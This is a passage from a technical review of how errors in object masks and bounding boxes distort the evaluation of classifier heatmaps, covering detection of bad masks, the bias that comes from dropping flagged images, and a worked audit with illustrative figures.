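The significance tests in the paper use the absolute ranks, so a significant difference between two segments may partly reflect how easy each is to detect. Using several heatmap methods doesn't solve this, because the same segments would be missing for all of them. Hinns and Martens compared six methods on the Chihuahua photographs and found that they largely agreed, but cautioned that missed segments can make the agreement misleading.

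To show the problem, they also report each segment's relative rank and the number of photographs it appears in. Relative ranks have their own bias, because a segmenter probably finds eyes most often in close-ups, where eyes may also matter more to the classifier.

Comparing classifiers on the same photographs is more reliable, because the masks stay the same. Hinns and Martens trained several classifiers on photographs of zebras and horses, varying the share of zebra photographs with a watermark from none to all. They then computed tables for test photographs that all had watermarks. The watermark began to rank highly once about 15% of the training zebra photographs had one. At 25%, accuracy still differed by only 3.6 points between test photographs with and without watermarks. The segmenter's errors can't easily explain the change in rank, since only the classifier had changed.

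However, the researchers already knew about the shortcut and had put "watermark" on the list of names. A shortcut that isn't on the list gets no mask and no row in the table. The researchers acknowledge that wrong names, missed objects and masks that cover too large or too small a part all make the tables less useful, and that choosing the names requires expert oversight.

### Training with boxes that are too large

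Bounding boxes are cheaper to draw than masks, but they include background. Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023), in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, tested how much the size of the box matters when boxes help to train a classifier. Besides the usual penalty for wrong labels, their classifiers receive a penalty for heatmaps that don't fit the boxes. They compared several penalties, including

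Energy loss = −(region share)

L1 loss = average over all pixels of |M − Â|

where M is 1 inside the box and 0 outside, and Â is the heatmap rescaled to a maximum of 1.

In one experiment, enlarging the training boxes by 10%, 25% and 50% had essentially no effect on classifiers trained with the Energy loss, but those trained with the L1 loss became markedly worse as the boxes grew.

The difference follows from the formulas. Suppose a bird's box is 100 × 100 pixels and the heatmap lies entirely on the bird. If each side of the box grows by 50%, the region share is still 1, so the Energy loss does not push the classifier to change its heatmap. The L1 loss requires a score of 1 at every pixel in the box. The larger box adds 12,500 background pixels, and the classifier can reduce the penalty only by spreading its heatmap over them.

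This robustness covers only enlarged boxes, which still contain the whole object. A box that is too small or shifted to one side cuts off part of the object, and the Energy loss would then penalise the classifier for using that part. If a box surrounded only one of two birds, the loss would also penalise the classifier for using the other. Rao and colleagues didn't report tests of errors like these.

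Even when region share is a robust training target, it can be an unreliable measurement because it depends on the size of the box. If a box covers 20% of an image and its width and height each grow by 50%, it covers 45%, and a flat heatmap's region share rises from 0.20 to 0.45. A detector that draws loose boxes therefore inflates heatmap scores.

### Moving the centres of boxes

In *CREG*, Tan, Feng and Du (2026) moved boxes instead of enlarging them. They studied vision-language models rather than classifiers. These models answer questions about images, such as whether a cup is to the left or right of a bottle, or above or below it. CREG centres a compass on the bottle, adds up the heatmap's scores in eight directions, and measures the angle between the strongest direction and the true direction to the cup. This angle averages about 90° for random heatmaps.

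Tan and colleagues added random noise of 50 pixels to the centres of both boxes. This changed the heatmaps' error by at most 3.7° across four models, but it added 24.2° to the error of a control that computes the direction from the box centres alone. They conclude that CREG doesn't depend critically on precise boxes.

The change was small partly because the heatmaps were already inaccurate. The best heatmap method on each of three datasets had an average error between 47° and 61°. Independent errors combine roughly as the square root of the sum of their squares, so adding an error of 24° to one of 55° gives about 60°. Even if the box noise had its full effect, the score would have risen by only about 5°.

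Another of their experiments suggests that the bottle's location has little effect on the score. They placed the compass at other points in the image and measured the error relative to the direction from each point to the cup.

| Centre of the compass | Error, COCO-Pairs | Error, VG-Spatial |
|---|---|---|
| The correct object | 58.1° | 54.4° |
| A random point | 54.0° | 50.4° |
| A random point in the background | 49.0° | 49.6° |

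The correct centre did no better than a random one. Tan and colleagues point out that a heatmap concentrated on the cup could produce this result, because it would indicate the cup's direction from almost anywhere. In that case, the score could still depend on the cup, but it would not be evidence that the model had compared the cup's position with the bottle's.

Insensitivity to small box errors is a strength if a completely wrong region still changes the score. The Energy loss comes closer to meeting this condition. Classifiers trained with boxes 50% too large still focused on objects much more than those trained without boxes, so the boxes had an effect. CREG's score was just as good with a random centre, so its stability under noise is no evidence that it measures a relation between two objects. A later section describes more general tests that deliberately corrupt masks.

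### Scoring a heatmap against boxes that shaped it

A high region share or pointing-game score is weak evidence if the boxes that judge the heatmap also helped to make it. Zhou, Johnston and Bent (2026), in *Det-LIME*, adapted LIME to explain detectors that find seals and penguins in drone photographs. Their method applies LIME to a score for how well each detection survives, then multiplies each superpixel's coefficient by two further numbers:

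- the fraction of the superpixel that lies inside the detected box
- a weight that falls with distance d from the centre of the box, exp(−3d/r), where r is the length of the box's diagonal

A superpixel completely outside every box therefore gets a score of zero, even if hiding it made the seal undetectable. A pixel at the corner of a box gets 22% of the weight of one at the centre.

In a pointing game with hand-drawn boxes, Det-LIME scored 96% on 75 seals, compared with 52% for the best other version of LIME. On 279 penguins, the scores were 98.9% and 36.2%. But Det-LIME uses the detector's boxes to weight LIME's coefficients, and if the detector found the animal accurately, this weighting alone would put most of the highest points inside the hand-drawn box. Applying the weighting to random coefficients would show how much of the score comes from the detector's boxes, but the paper doesn't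 include this control.

The same paper also measures the proportion of high-scoring pixels that lie inside the box. For the 279 penguins, this was 39.8% with Det-LIME and 40.2% with the best other version. Det-LIME moved the peak into the box without concentrating more of the high-scoring area there. It did better than the other versions on seals, with 52.3% compared with 37.3%.

Using hand-drawn boxes makes the test less circular than using the detector's boxes for both steps. However, Zhou and colleagues dropped every detection that matched no hand-drawn box, so the scores leave out false detections such as black ice mistaken for a seal. They acknowledge that their measures aren't fully independent of the detector and suggest insertion and deletion tests for future work.

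In *Rethinking Explainer Trust*, Somani and Prasad describe a test in which the segmentation depends on the heatmap. They prompt SAM 2, the successor to SAM, with the highest and lowest points of a classifier's heatmap and use the resulting mask in place of the true outline. They measure how much of the mask the heatmap covers and how much of the heatmap falls outside it. If a heatmap wrongly highlights the branch under a bird, SAM 2 will probably outline the branch, and the heatmap will get a good score. The test can therefore show that a heatmap covers only part of what it highlights, but not that it highlights the wrong thing.

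Circularity can also arise when the classifier and the detector are separate models. If both learned from photographs of blackbirds among reeds, the detector may include the reeds in its box and the classifier may rely on them. A heatmap that highlights the reeds would then have a high region share.

### How well ImageNet's boxes agree with a detector's

Many tests of heatmaps use ImageNet, whose validation photographs all have boxes drawn and checked by people. In *Corner Cases*, Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025) compared these boxes with Grounding DINO's. The mean IoU was 0.87, but 139 of the 1,000 classes had a mean below 0.80. The researchers took this as evidence that most of ImageNet's boxes are correct.

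Two boxes of equal size with an IoU of 0.87 each have 7% of their area outside the other. If a heatmap's score is spread evenly over the object's box, replacing one box with the other changes the region share by about 7%, for example from 0.60 to 0.56. At an IoU of 0.80, the change is about 11%.

As with Grounding DINO's boxes for COCO, a mean IoU may not reveal that the boxes in some photographs don't overlap at all. In those photographs, the region share could fall from nearly 1 to zero. The comparison also can't show which box is wrong when the two differ.

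ImageNet is an easy case for both the detector and the heatmap. Fatima and colleagues found that its objects fill about half the image on average and are usually near the centre. A flat heatmap would therefore get a region share of about 0.5, and one that always peaked at the centre would do well in the pointing game. Detectors may agree less with human boxes when objects are small or far from the centre.

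Masks of small objects caused more trouble. Fatima and colleagues cut out objects, resized them and placed them on backgrounds from which they had removed the original object. When they cut out the objects with SAM instead of using the contents of ImageNet's bounding boxes, the accuracy of one classifier, ConvNeXt, fell from 79.8% to 67.8% for large objects in the centre of their original backgrounds. They blame poor masks of small, thin objects such as insects. The boxes also contain some of the object's surroundings, which a classifier can use, so losing these could explain part of the drop.

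### Does agreement with a mask test the classifier?

Even when object masks are perfect, comparing heatmaps with them has a more basic problem. Baniecki and colleagues objected in 2023 that this comparison mainly evaluates the classifier, not the explanation method. Their objection applies when a classifier relies on the background, as do Petsiuk and colleagues' doubts about the pointing game.

In *Corner Cases*, Fatima and colleagues shrank objects to 56 pixels in images 224 pixels wide. ConvNeXt labelled 59.6% of them correctly on their original backgrounds and 20.2% on random ones. A faithful heatmap would therefore have to give the background a large part of the score for many of these images.

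Training also changes the region share when the explanation method stays the same. Rao and colleagues raised it by up to 23 points by retraining classifiers with boxes for only 25 photographs. Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021), in *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*, discuss a similar effect in adversarially robust classifiers, which keep their predictions when someone makes tiny changes to an image to mislead them. Heatmaps for these classifiers tend to concentrate more on the object.

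But the explanation method matters too. Wang and colleagues developed a method that produced more concentrated heatmaps even for ordinary classifiers. Somani and Prasad applied nine methods to the same classifier and compared the heatmaps with reference masks from Pascal VOC. The mean IoU ranged from 0.40 to 0.71 across the methods.

One reply to the objection is to compare explanation methods on the same classifier and images. This removes differences between classifiers, but methods that outline objects still score well, whatever evidence the classifier uses. Suppose a classifier gets 40% of its evidence from the bird and 60% from the reeds. A faithful heatmap has a region share of 0.4, while a method that highlights the most prominent object gets 1.0.

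ReLaX and Segment Attribution Tables are meant to describe the classifier, so it is not a flaw that their scores depend on it, provided that the heatmap is already known to be faithful and the masks are accurate. Otherwise, a low share for a layer could mean that the classifier does not use the layer, that the heatmap missed evidence there, or that the segmenter cut the layer off.

Hiding the object can help tell these cases apart. If hiding the bird lowers the probability of "red-winged blackbird" from 0.9 to 0.1 and hiding the reeds changes nothing, a region share of 0.2 for the bird suggests a fault in the heatmap or the mask. If hiding the reeds causes the drop instead, 0.2 may be about right. Each test needs its own mask, which people should check before using the result to judge a heatmap.

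## Flagging bad masks without reference masks

People can check the masks behind a few dozen explanations by eye. For thousands of new photographs without reference masks, users need some other sign that a mask may be wrong. Researchers have tested several such signs, mostly on medical and aerial images. They measured how well each sign finds bad masks, but not whether the flagged masks led to bad explanations, so that link is an inference here.

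### A second model as referee

*Cross-Model Agreement as a Deployment-Time Reliability Signal for Automatic Polyp Segmentation* (Gupta and Singla, 2026) runs a second segmenter on the same image and checks whether the two masks match. The segmenters outline polyps, growths in the colon that can become cancerous, in colonoscopy images.

They measured the match with the Dice coefficient:

Dice = 2 × overlap / (size of mask A + size of mask B)

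The bird masks in the first section have 10,000 and 12,000 pixels and overlap by 9,000, so their Dice score is 18,000/22,000, or 0.82. Dice and IoU always rank masks in the same order, because IoU = Dice / (2 − Dice).

The method has four steps:

1. The primary model, a small network called YOLOv8n-Seg, outlines the polyp.
2. A second model, the referee, outlines the polyp in the same image.
3. The Dice between the two masks is the agreement score.
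4. If the score is below a chosen cut-off, the primary model's mask gets a flag.

Reference masks are used only to test the method. Gupta and Singla counted a mask as a failure if its Dice with the reference mask was below 0.50, which is equivalent to an IoU below one third. They trained the primary model on one dataset and tested it on 1,223 images from four others. Their counts imply that 236 of the masks (19%) failed.

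The table gives the area under the ROC curve (AUC) for four referees. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen failure has a lower agreement score than a randomly chosen acceptable mask, so 0.5 is chance.

| Referee | Relation to the primary model | AUC, all images | AUC, neither mask empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SegFormer-B0 | Different architecture | 0.960 | 0.876 |
| UNet++ | Different architecture | 0.938 | – |
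| Second YOLOv8n-Seg | Same architecture, separate training | 0.923 | 0.783 |
| MedSAM | Different architecture, but starts from a box around the primary model's mask | 0.863 | – |

*Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation* (Zenk, Zimmerer and colleagues, 2024), an earlier benchmark, supports the general idea. It compared many signals of segmentation failure on five collections of 3D scans, and agreement between separately trained models was the best signal.

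Gupta and Singla also varied the Dice threshold below which a mask counted as a failure, using the second YOLOv8n-Seg to check the masks. Raising the threshold from 0.30 to 0.70 lowered the AUC only slightly, from 0.940 to 0.911. Even a threshold of 0.70 is lenient for an explanation. The retinal layer in the previous section that lost 3 of its 10 pixels of thickness would pass with a Dice of 0.82, yet its region share fell from 0.50 to 0.35.

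### Most of the failures were empty masks

In 177 of the 236 failures, the primary model produced an empty mask, which can be detected without a second model. Flagging only the empty masks would give an AUC of 0.875, higher than that of MedSAM's agreement score. At its best cut-off, MedSAM's score flagged exactly 177 masks, almost certainly the empty ones, and missed the other 59 failures.

SegFormer also helped find failures among masks that weren't empty. Its precision of 0.762 and recall of 0.894 at the best cut-off work out to about 277 flagged masks, of which 211 were failures. Excluding empty masks leaves 100 flagged masks, of which 34 were failures. Those 34 were 58% of all failures among the non-empty masks. Gupta and Singla chose the cut-off using the same images, so results on new images would probably be slightly worse.

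The empty masks also account for most of the benefit of discarding images. With the second YOLOv8n-Seg as referee, discarding the 20% of images with the lowest agreement raised the mean Dice from 0.731 to 0.861. Discarding only the images with empty masks (14% of the total) would have raised it to about 0.855.

The result depends on how empty masks are scored. Gupta and Singla set agreement to zero if either mask was empty, even if both were. This worked because an empty mask was always wrong in their datasets. Both YOLO models produced empty masks for 130 images. If the rule had treated two empty masks as perfect agreement, more than half of the failures would have received the highest possible score.

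Neither rule suits a pipeline that looks for named concepts. A female red-winged blackbird usually has no red shoulder patch, so an empty mask for the patch is correct, and flagging every such photograph would produce mostly false alarms. But accepting an empty mask whenever two models agree would hide cases where the model misses the whole object, which are common with SAM 3. Checking a sample of photographs with empty masks by hand would show which problem is larger for a given concept.

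### When both models are wrong

Agreement is only useful if the two models tend to fail on different images. The second YOLOv8n-Seg also drew nothing in 73% of the 177 images where the primary model drew nothing. Gupta and Singla had already removed 25 of their original 1,248 images because both SegFormer and the primary model drew nothing in them. Counting those images, SegFormer shared 25 of the primary model's 202 misses, or 12%. This difference probably explains much of SegFormer's advantage, although SegFormer may have drawn some of its masks in the wrong place.

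Two models can also draw the same wrong outline. In one image, the primary model and SegFormer had an agreement score of 0.793, but the primary model's Dice with the reference mask was only 0.467. All the trained referees learned from the same dataset as the primary model, which makes shared mistakes more likely.

The same thing could easily happen with a concept like "red shoulder patch". Suppose the patch has 500 pixels, but two segmenters learned from captions that mostly described the whole wing. One segmenter marks 3,000 pixels, including the patch, and the other marks 2,900, with an overlap of 2,800. The Dice score between the two masks is 5,600/5,900, or 0.95, but the first mask's Dice score with the true patch is 1,000/3,500, or 0.29. Because the two masks agree, the first would not be flagged, and a removal test using it would hide the wing and attribute the whole effect to the patch.

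MedSAM's poor result suggests a risk in pipelines that combine a detector with a segmenter. If Grounding DINO draws a box around the wrong object, SAM and any other segmenter that starts from the same box will probably produce similar outlines. The model used to check the mask therefore needs to find the object independently. Polyp segmentation also has only one class, so the study couldn't test whether models agree on an object's name, and naming seems to be SAM 3's main weakness.

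### Scoring a mask against the image

A mask can also be checked against the picture and the name of the class. Cao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Mask Fidelity*, did this for aerial photographs with classes such as "building" and "road". They made two copies of each image, a keep view with everything outside the mask blurred and an erase view with everything inside it blurred. RemoteCLIP, a version of CLIP for aerial images, then estimated the probability of the class in each copy. The score is

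F = P(class | keep view) − P(class | erase view)

If "building" has a probability of 0.8 in the keep view and 0.3 in the erase view, F is 0.5. If the mask shifts halfway off the building, part of the roof disappears from the keep view and reappears in the erase view, so F should fall.

To test the score, the researchers corrupted human masks and counted how often the original scored higher than the corrupted version. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

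| Corruption | Original scored higher, range over ten datasets | All image–class pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Shifted | 70–92% | 82% |
| Eroded (shrunk) | 52–86% | 63% |
| Dilated (enlarged) | 0–61% | 54% |

The score detects shifts well, erosion less reliably and dilation hardly at all. The 0% for dilation comes from a dataset of buildings in Massachusetts, where the enlarged mask always scored at least as high as the original. The original masks in that dataset had an average F of −0.28, meaning the class was more probable with the masked area hidden than with only that area visible. Isolated roofs are probably hard to recognise at one metre per pixel, and an enlarged mask includes more of the surrounding streets and gardens that suggest buildings. The failure to detect dilation is a serious problem for heatmap tests, because a mask that is too large inflates the region share.

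The researchers also compared F with expert judgement. Three experts each chose the better of two masks for the same image, one drawn by people and one produced by a model based on SAM 3. On the 279 pairs with a majority verdict, F ranked the experts' choice higher 81% of the time, compared with 68% for SAM 3's own confidence. F's agreement with the experts was 89% for man-made objects and 71% for land cover such as cropland.

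A user with only one mask would need a cut-off for F, and the same cut-off is unlikely to work for every dataset, because the average F of the human masks ranged from −0.28 to 0.30 across the datasets. F may also work poorly for small parts of objects, since Kazmierczak and colleagues found that CLIP's scores for a concept hardly changed when the concept disappeared but the class stayed the same. The model used to compute F should also be separate from the classifier under study. If that classifier recognises blackbirds by the reeds, it would give a perfect mask of the bird a low score.

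Success on artificially corrupted masks may not carry over to real errors, so Zenk and colleagues advise against relying on such masks. For example, in *Medical Image Segmentation Is Now Just Another Coding Task*, Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026) had AI coding agents write segmenters and then train models, partly on corrupted examples, to estimate the quality of the masks. The estimates had a rank correlation with true Dice of 0.66 to 0.88 across different images, but only 0.25 across different versions of a mask for the same image. They could therefore help to flag difficult images but not to choose the better of two masks. Having the agents look at the masks didn't solve this. The agents rated 91% of their revised masks as improvements, but only 50% had a higher Dice.

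### Moving the box slightly

SAM and similar models can return quite different masks when the input box moves slightly. Germani, Nyangoh-Timoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Prompt Dependence to Evaluate Segmentation Reliability in Gynecological MRI*, tested whether this instability reveals bad masks of the bladder and uterus. They shifted and resized each box by increasing amounts and recorded the stability margin, the smallest change that altered the mask by more than a set tolerance. They then trained a small network to predict the margin directly. They also estimated prompt ambiguity, or how widely reasonable boxes could vary for the same image.

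| Model and organ | Correlation of margin with Dice | Correlation of ambiguity with Dice |
|---|---|---|
| MobileSAM, bladder | 0.36 | −0.45 |
| MobileSAM, uterus | 0.44 | −0.30 |
| MedSAM, bladder | 0.21 | −0.30 |
| MedSAM, uterus | −0.46 | −0.37 |

Most of the correlations have the expected sign but are modest. A correlation of 0.45 accounts for about 20% of the variation in Dice. The two measures work better together. For MobileSAM on the bladder, the mean Dice was 0.29 for images with high ambiguity and a small margin, compared with 0.73 for images with neither.

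The MedSAM result for the uterus has the opposite sign, so the more stable masks were worse. The predicted margins there were all below 0.0004, while the smallest change the researchers tried was 0.005, so the predictions may not be meaningful. Ambiguity was the more dependable warning because it had the expected sign in all four cases.

The study took its boxes from reference masks or imitated such boxes, so they were usually around the right organ. A detector may draw a box around the wrong object. If Grounding DINO draws a box for "nest" around a clump of leaves, moving the box a few pixels will probably give nearly the same mask of the leaves, so the test would count that mask as stable.

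### Disagreement within an ensemble

Using a segmenter's own confidence requires no extra model, but that confidence can stay high when the images change. Shet, Liang and Zhang (2026), in *Reliability analysis for BraTS-GoAT segmentation*, compared it with disagreement in an ensemble of three copies of a brain-tumour segmenter, trained with different random seeds. They measured disagreement by how much the copies' probabilities varied at each point. They then degraded 271 scans in several ways, including blur and uneven brightness.

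With the most uneven brightness, the average Dice of a single model fell from 0.900 to 0.882. The model's uncertainty rose by only about 5%, while disagreement in the ensemble rose by 23%. With the strongest blur, disagreement rose by 31%. Ensemble disagreement is therefore a much better sign than a single model's uncertainty that a new set of scans differs from the training data.

It is less clear that disagreement identifies individual scans with bad masks. These figures are averages over all the scans, and disagreement rose by far more than accuracy fell, so many scans with raised disagreement may have had good masks. Uncertainty also became slightly worse at locating errors within a scan as the degradation increased. On the official validation scans of BraTS-GoAT, a brain-tumour segmentation challenge, the segmenter often missed small, separate tumours, and Shet and colleagues couldn't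 test whether disagreement would have flagged these misses. Three copies of one network trained on the same data could easily all miss the same tumours, as the two YOLO models did with polyps.

### What to do with a flag

A flag is a reason to doubt the parts of an explanation that depend on the mask. If the mask was used only to compute a region's share of the heatmap, the user can withhold that number and still show the heatmap. If the mask defined the regions for LIME, the whole explanation is in doubt. A flag isn't evidence that the classifier made a mistake.

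About two thirds of the non-empty masks that SegFormer's agreement score flagged were acceptable by the study's standard. Withholding every flagged explanation would discard many good ones, so a warning makes more sense when the stakes are low. The warning should identify the doubtful region where possible. *CheXmask-U* (2025) provides uncertainty estimates for individual points on organ outlines in chest X-rays, because a mask can look acceptable overall but be unreliable in the region a user needs.

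Having a person check masks is safer but can take a lot of work. Oliveira-Stahl, Schroder and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Software Ensembles for Hippocampal Segmentation*, used uncertainty from three programs to flag masks of the hippocampus, a part of the brain. They estimate that a reviewer would have to inspect about 35 of every 100 masks to find roughly 15 failures. *Region-aware error triage for medical image segmentation with groupwise conformal risk control* (2026) points out that a reviewer can't tell from a score alone how much of an image to inspect or what fraction of the errors will remain unseen.

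Work on withholding explanations has mostly looked at errors that don't come from masks. *Selective Explanations* (2024) presents a method that detects when a fast approximation has produced a low-quality explanation and improves it with a slower calculation, but the tests used text and tables. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is more relevant because it includes image classifiers, whose heatmaps became less stable as noise increased and the classifier's uncertainty rose. However, this was uncertainty about the classification, so the result doesn't show that uncertainty about a mask predicts a poor explanation. The direct approach, covered in the next section, is to estimate how much the explanation changes when the mask changes.

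### How dropping flagged images biases a finding

Dropping every flagged image can make a summary of a whole dataset less accurate, even if every remaining mask is perfect. Suppose a researcher wants to know how often a classifier relies on reeds to recognise blackbirds. The bird is in clear view in 700 of 1,000 photographs and partly hidden in the other 300. Dropping the flagged images removes 10% of the clear photographs and 70% of the others.

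| Photographs | All | Classifier relies on reeds | Kept | Kept and relies on reeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear view | 700 | 70 (10%) | 630 | 63 (10%) |
| Partly hidden | 300 | 180 (60%) | 90 | 54 (60%) |
| Total | 1,000 | 250 (25%) | 720 | 117 (16%) |

The researcher would report that the classifier uses the shortcut in 16% of photographs when the true figure is 25%. Collecting more photographs wouldn't correct this underestimate.

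This bias arises only if the images that are hard to segment are also the ones where the classifier uses shortcuts. Images of small objects may well meet both conditions. Fatima and colleagues suspected that SAM outlined small, thin objects poorly. Their classifier also relied heavily on the background when objects were small.

Related research has found similar effects. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) reports that letting classifiers abstain when uncertain raised average accuracy but could widen gaps between groups, especially when the classifiers relied on misleading cues. Brain-imaging researchers often exclude scans where the person moved too much. Peverill, Russell and colleagues (2025) note in *Balancing Data Quality and Bias* that movement is related to many participant characteristics, so excluding these scans can bias the results.

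One precaution is to repeat the analysis with several cut-offs. *Pregistered movie-fMRI analyses reveal altered visual feature encoding in autism in pSTS* reports brain-imaging results under three limits on movement, because strict limits tend to exclude younger children and those with more pronounced autistic traits. In the blackbird example, the estimate would rise from 16% towards 25% as the researcher kept more of the flagged photographs, but bad masks could then distort it too.

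The researcher could also give more weight to the kinds of photographs that the flag removes most often. Counting each of the 90 remaining photographs of partly hidden birds 3.3 times, and each clear photograph 1.1 times, brings the estimate back to 25%. But this assumes that the remaining photographs are typical of their group, and it can't work if the flag removes a whole group. Drawing masks by hand for a random sample of the flagged photographs, such as 50 of the 280, avoids both problems. The researcher could use the sample to estimate how often the classifier relies on reeds in the flagged photographs, then combine that estimate with the result for the rest.

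## Measuring and correcting the effect of mask errors on an explanation

Measuring how much a mask error changes an explanation requires reference masks, because a warning that the mask may be wrong doesn't give the size of the change. A few hundred reference masks can be enough, and they can also correct an average over the whole dataset.

The audit below tests the claim that 32% of a bird classifier's heatmap score falls on the background. A researcher computed this figure from 10,000 photographs with machine masks. The background share is one minus the bird's region share, so a photograph with an empty mask has a background share of 1. All figures in this audit are illustrative.

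### Comparing machine and reference masks

The researcher picks another 200 photographs at random from the same collection and draws a reference mask of the bird in each. The researcher then computes the background share of each photograph twice, once with the machine mask and once with the reference mask. The heatmap is the same both times, so any difference comes from the masks. The average background share is 0.33 with machine masks and 0.27 with reference masks.

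The differences have a mean of 0.06 and a standard deviation of 0.10. The standard error of the mean is 0.10/√200, or 0.007, which gives a 95% interval of 0.046 to 0.074. The 32% figure therefore fails the check, because the machine masks clearly overstate the background share. It would have passed if the whole interval had stayed within a tolerance set in advance, such as ±0.02.

The standard deviation also gives some indication of the kind of error. If the segmenter had missed the whole bird in 8% of the photographs and made no other mistakes, the mean difference would again be about 0.06, but the standard deviation would be about 0.20. A standard deviation of 0.10 is consistent with smaller errors in more photographs, such as about a quarter of the masks each leaving out a wing or tail that holds 0.23 of the heatmap's score.

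### Injecting errors of known size

The next step is to add errors to the reference masks and recompute the background share. This shows which errors could have produced the difference of 0.06 and how large they would have to be.

Stillwagon, VandeLoo and Forest (2026), in *Maximum Matching Accuracy*, provide a recipe that suits this step. They damaged reference masks of cells in microscope images to test measures of segmentation quality, increasing each kind of damage over nine steps:

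- Erosion removes the outermost layer of pixels from every mask at each step, and dilation adds a layer.
- Splitting divides 30% of the masks in two.
- Merging joins 20% of the masks to their nearest neighbour.
- Removal deletes 20% of the remaining masks, which leaves about 13% after nine steps.
- Addition places ten false circular masks in empty areas.
- Shifting moves half of the masks in random directions, by one pixel at the first step and nine at the last.

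Some measures were unaffected by a whole category of error. SEG, for example, kept a perfect score however many false masks the researchers added. Similarly, the background share doesn't change when a false mask covers an area to which the heatmap gives no weight. Testing each kind of error separately reveals these gaps.

The table shows the expected results for a simple case. The bird is a square 100 pixels wide in an image 224 pixels wide. The heatmap has 73% of its score spread evenly over the bird and 27% evenly over the rest of the image.

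| Injected error | Background share |
|---|---|
| None | 0.27 |
| 5% of all pixels switched at random | 0.29 |
| Erosion by 1 pixel on each side | 0.30 |
| Erosion by 5 pixels on each side | 0.41 |
| Dilation by 5 pixels on each side | 0.26 |
| Sideways shift by 5 pixels | 0.30 |
| Sideways shift by 50 pixels | 0.60 |
| Merged with a neighbouring object of the same size | 0.20 |
| Split in two, with only one half kept | 0.64 |
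| Removed | 1.00 |

Dilation and merging lower the background share, but the segmenter in the audit raised it, so its main errors must be masks that miss parts of birds or are in the wrong place. Dilation has little effect here because the score drops sharply at the bird's edge. It would have a larger effect with a coarse Grad-CAM heatmap, which extends past the edge.

This step undermines a claim if realistic mask errors alone could produce the result behind it. In the example, either eroding every mask by two pixels or removing 8% of the masks would raise a true share of 0.27 to about 0.33. Suppose the researcher wanted to claim that this classifier, with a share of 0.32, relies on the background more than another with a share of 0.27. Mask errors of that size could account for the whole difference, unless they affect both classifiers equally.

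Even careful people disagree about exactly where an object's edge is, which limits how precisely mask errors can be measured. To imitate this disagreement, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Context-measure*, eroded and dilated reference masks of camouflaged objects with the smallest standard filter, which moves the edge by about a pixel. Common measures of segmentation quality changed by 0.002 to 0.033 on average. A claim that depends on a difference this small needs masks from more than one annotator.

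*Boundary IoU* (2021), which also tests quality measures on simulated errors, warns that such errors may not fully represent those of real models. The researcher should therefore choose which errors to simulate by checking the 200 machine masks, using erosion if most of them are slightly too tight and removal if some are empty.

Another approach is to alter the photograph and study the errors the segmenter then makes. In *ConceptSMILE*, Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues (2026) altered regions of retinal photographs and recorded how the responses for concepts such as blood vessels changed. They compared concepts from MedSAM's masks with concepts from a vision-language model. MedSAM located the concepts better, but the vision-language model was more stable under some image artefacts. They also trained a simple model to predict the changes in response from which regions had been altered, and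 it reached an R² of 0.85 for MedSAM. This figure measures how predictable MedSAM's responses are, so a segmenter that always outlined the wrong vessel could score just as well.

### Why whole-object errors matter more than pixel noise

Random pixel noise is the easiest error to inject, but it poorly imitates the errors that current segmenters make. SAM 3 mostly misses or mislabels whole objects, and Zhu and colleagues found that on every benchmark, correcting its recognition helped more than giving it perfect outlines.

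Pixel noise and whole-object errors can have similar effects on an average but different effects on individual photographs. In the square-bird example, switching 5% of the pixels in every photograph raises the mean background share from 0.27 to 0.29, and removing the whole mask in 5% of the photographs raises it to 0.31. The pixel noise changes the share in each photograph by only about 0.02. Removing masks leaves 95% of the photographs with the correct value but gives the rest a background share of 1.00, so anyone who reads the explanation for one of these will conclude that the classifier ignored the bird.

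Whole-object errors are also harder to measure. In this example, pixel noise causes nearly the same error in every photograph, so a few reference masks would reveal it. A bird would be missing from the mask in only about 10 of 200 photographs, and the 95% interval for the mean error would be about ±0.02.

The detector is also more likely to miss birds that are small or partly hidden, and the classifier may rely more on the background in those photographs. If the true background share of such a photograph is 0.60, missing the bird raises the measured share by 0.40 instead of 0.73. A test that removes masks at random would then overstate the error, so the researcher should remove the masks of small and partly hidden birds more often, at rates taken from the 200 photographs.

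### Swapping masks between images

A score can also be nearly the same whichever photograph the mask comes from. To check for this, the researcher scores each heatmap with the reference mask from a different photograph. These masks have realistic shapes and sizes but outline the wrong bird.

Wang and colleagues applied this test, which they credit to Margolin and colleagues, to measures of segmentation quality. They selected good machine masks, paired each with the reference mask of another image and counted how often the wrong reference gave a higher score than the right one. This happened in less than 0.1% of cases for IoU and in 1.6% to 3.5% of cases, depending on the dataset, for the E-measure, a common alternative.

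Suppose in the bird audit, the average background share is 0.27 with each photograph's own mask and 0.68 with a mask from another photograph. The heatmaps then clearly follow the individual birds. If swapped masks also gave about 0.27, and fitted the heatmap better than the correct mask about half the time, the score would mainly reflect where birds tend to be in these photographs. The 32% claim would then not describe how the classifier treats particular birds, even if every mask were perfect. The CREG score for spatial relations had a similar weakness, since it did no worse when its compass was placed at a random point.

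*Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020) shows that this can happen with real heatmaps. It compares heatmaps for chest X-rays with hand-drawn masks of collapsed lungs, using a score that combines precision and recall. The average of all the training and validation masks, which is the same for every patient, scored 0.142. This matched or beat most of the heatmap methods, whose scores ranged from 0.024 to 0.224. A network trained to outline the collapsed area scored 0.404.

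The swap test is weak when the objects are similar in size and position. If every bird is in the centre and about the same size, a mask from another photograph covers almost the same pixels, and even a perfect heatmap will appear to fail. The researcher can avoid this by swapping in only masks that overlap little with the correct one. If there are too few such masks, the researcher can't tell from these photographs whether the heatmaps follow individual birds.

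### Correcting the average

The first step showed that 0.32 is too high. The same 200 photographs can provide a better estimate, and an interval around it, through prediction-powered inference. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues developed this method in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) to combine many machine predictions with a few trusted measurements.

Let f be a photograph's background share with the machine mask and Y its share with the reference mask. The researcher wants the mean of Y over the whole collection, and

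mean of Y = mean of f − mean of (f − Y)

The 10,000 photographs give a precise estimate of the first term on the right, and the 200 photographs give an estimate of the second. With N = 10,000 and n = 200, the corrected value is

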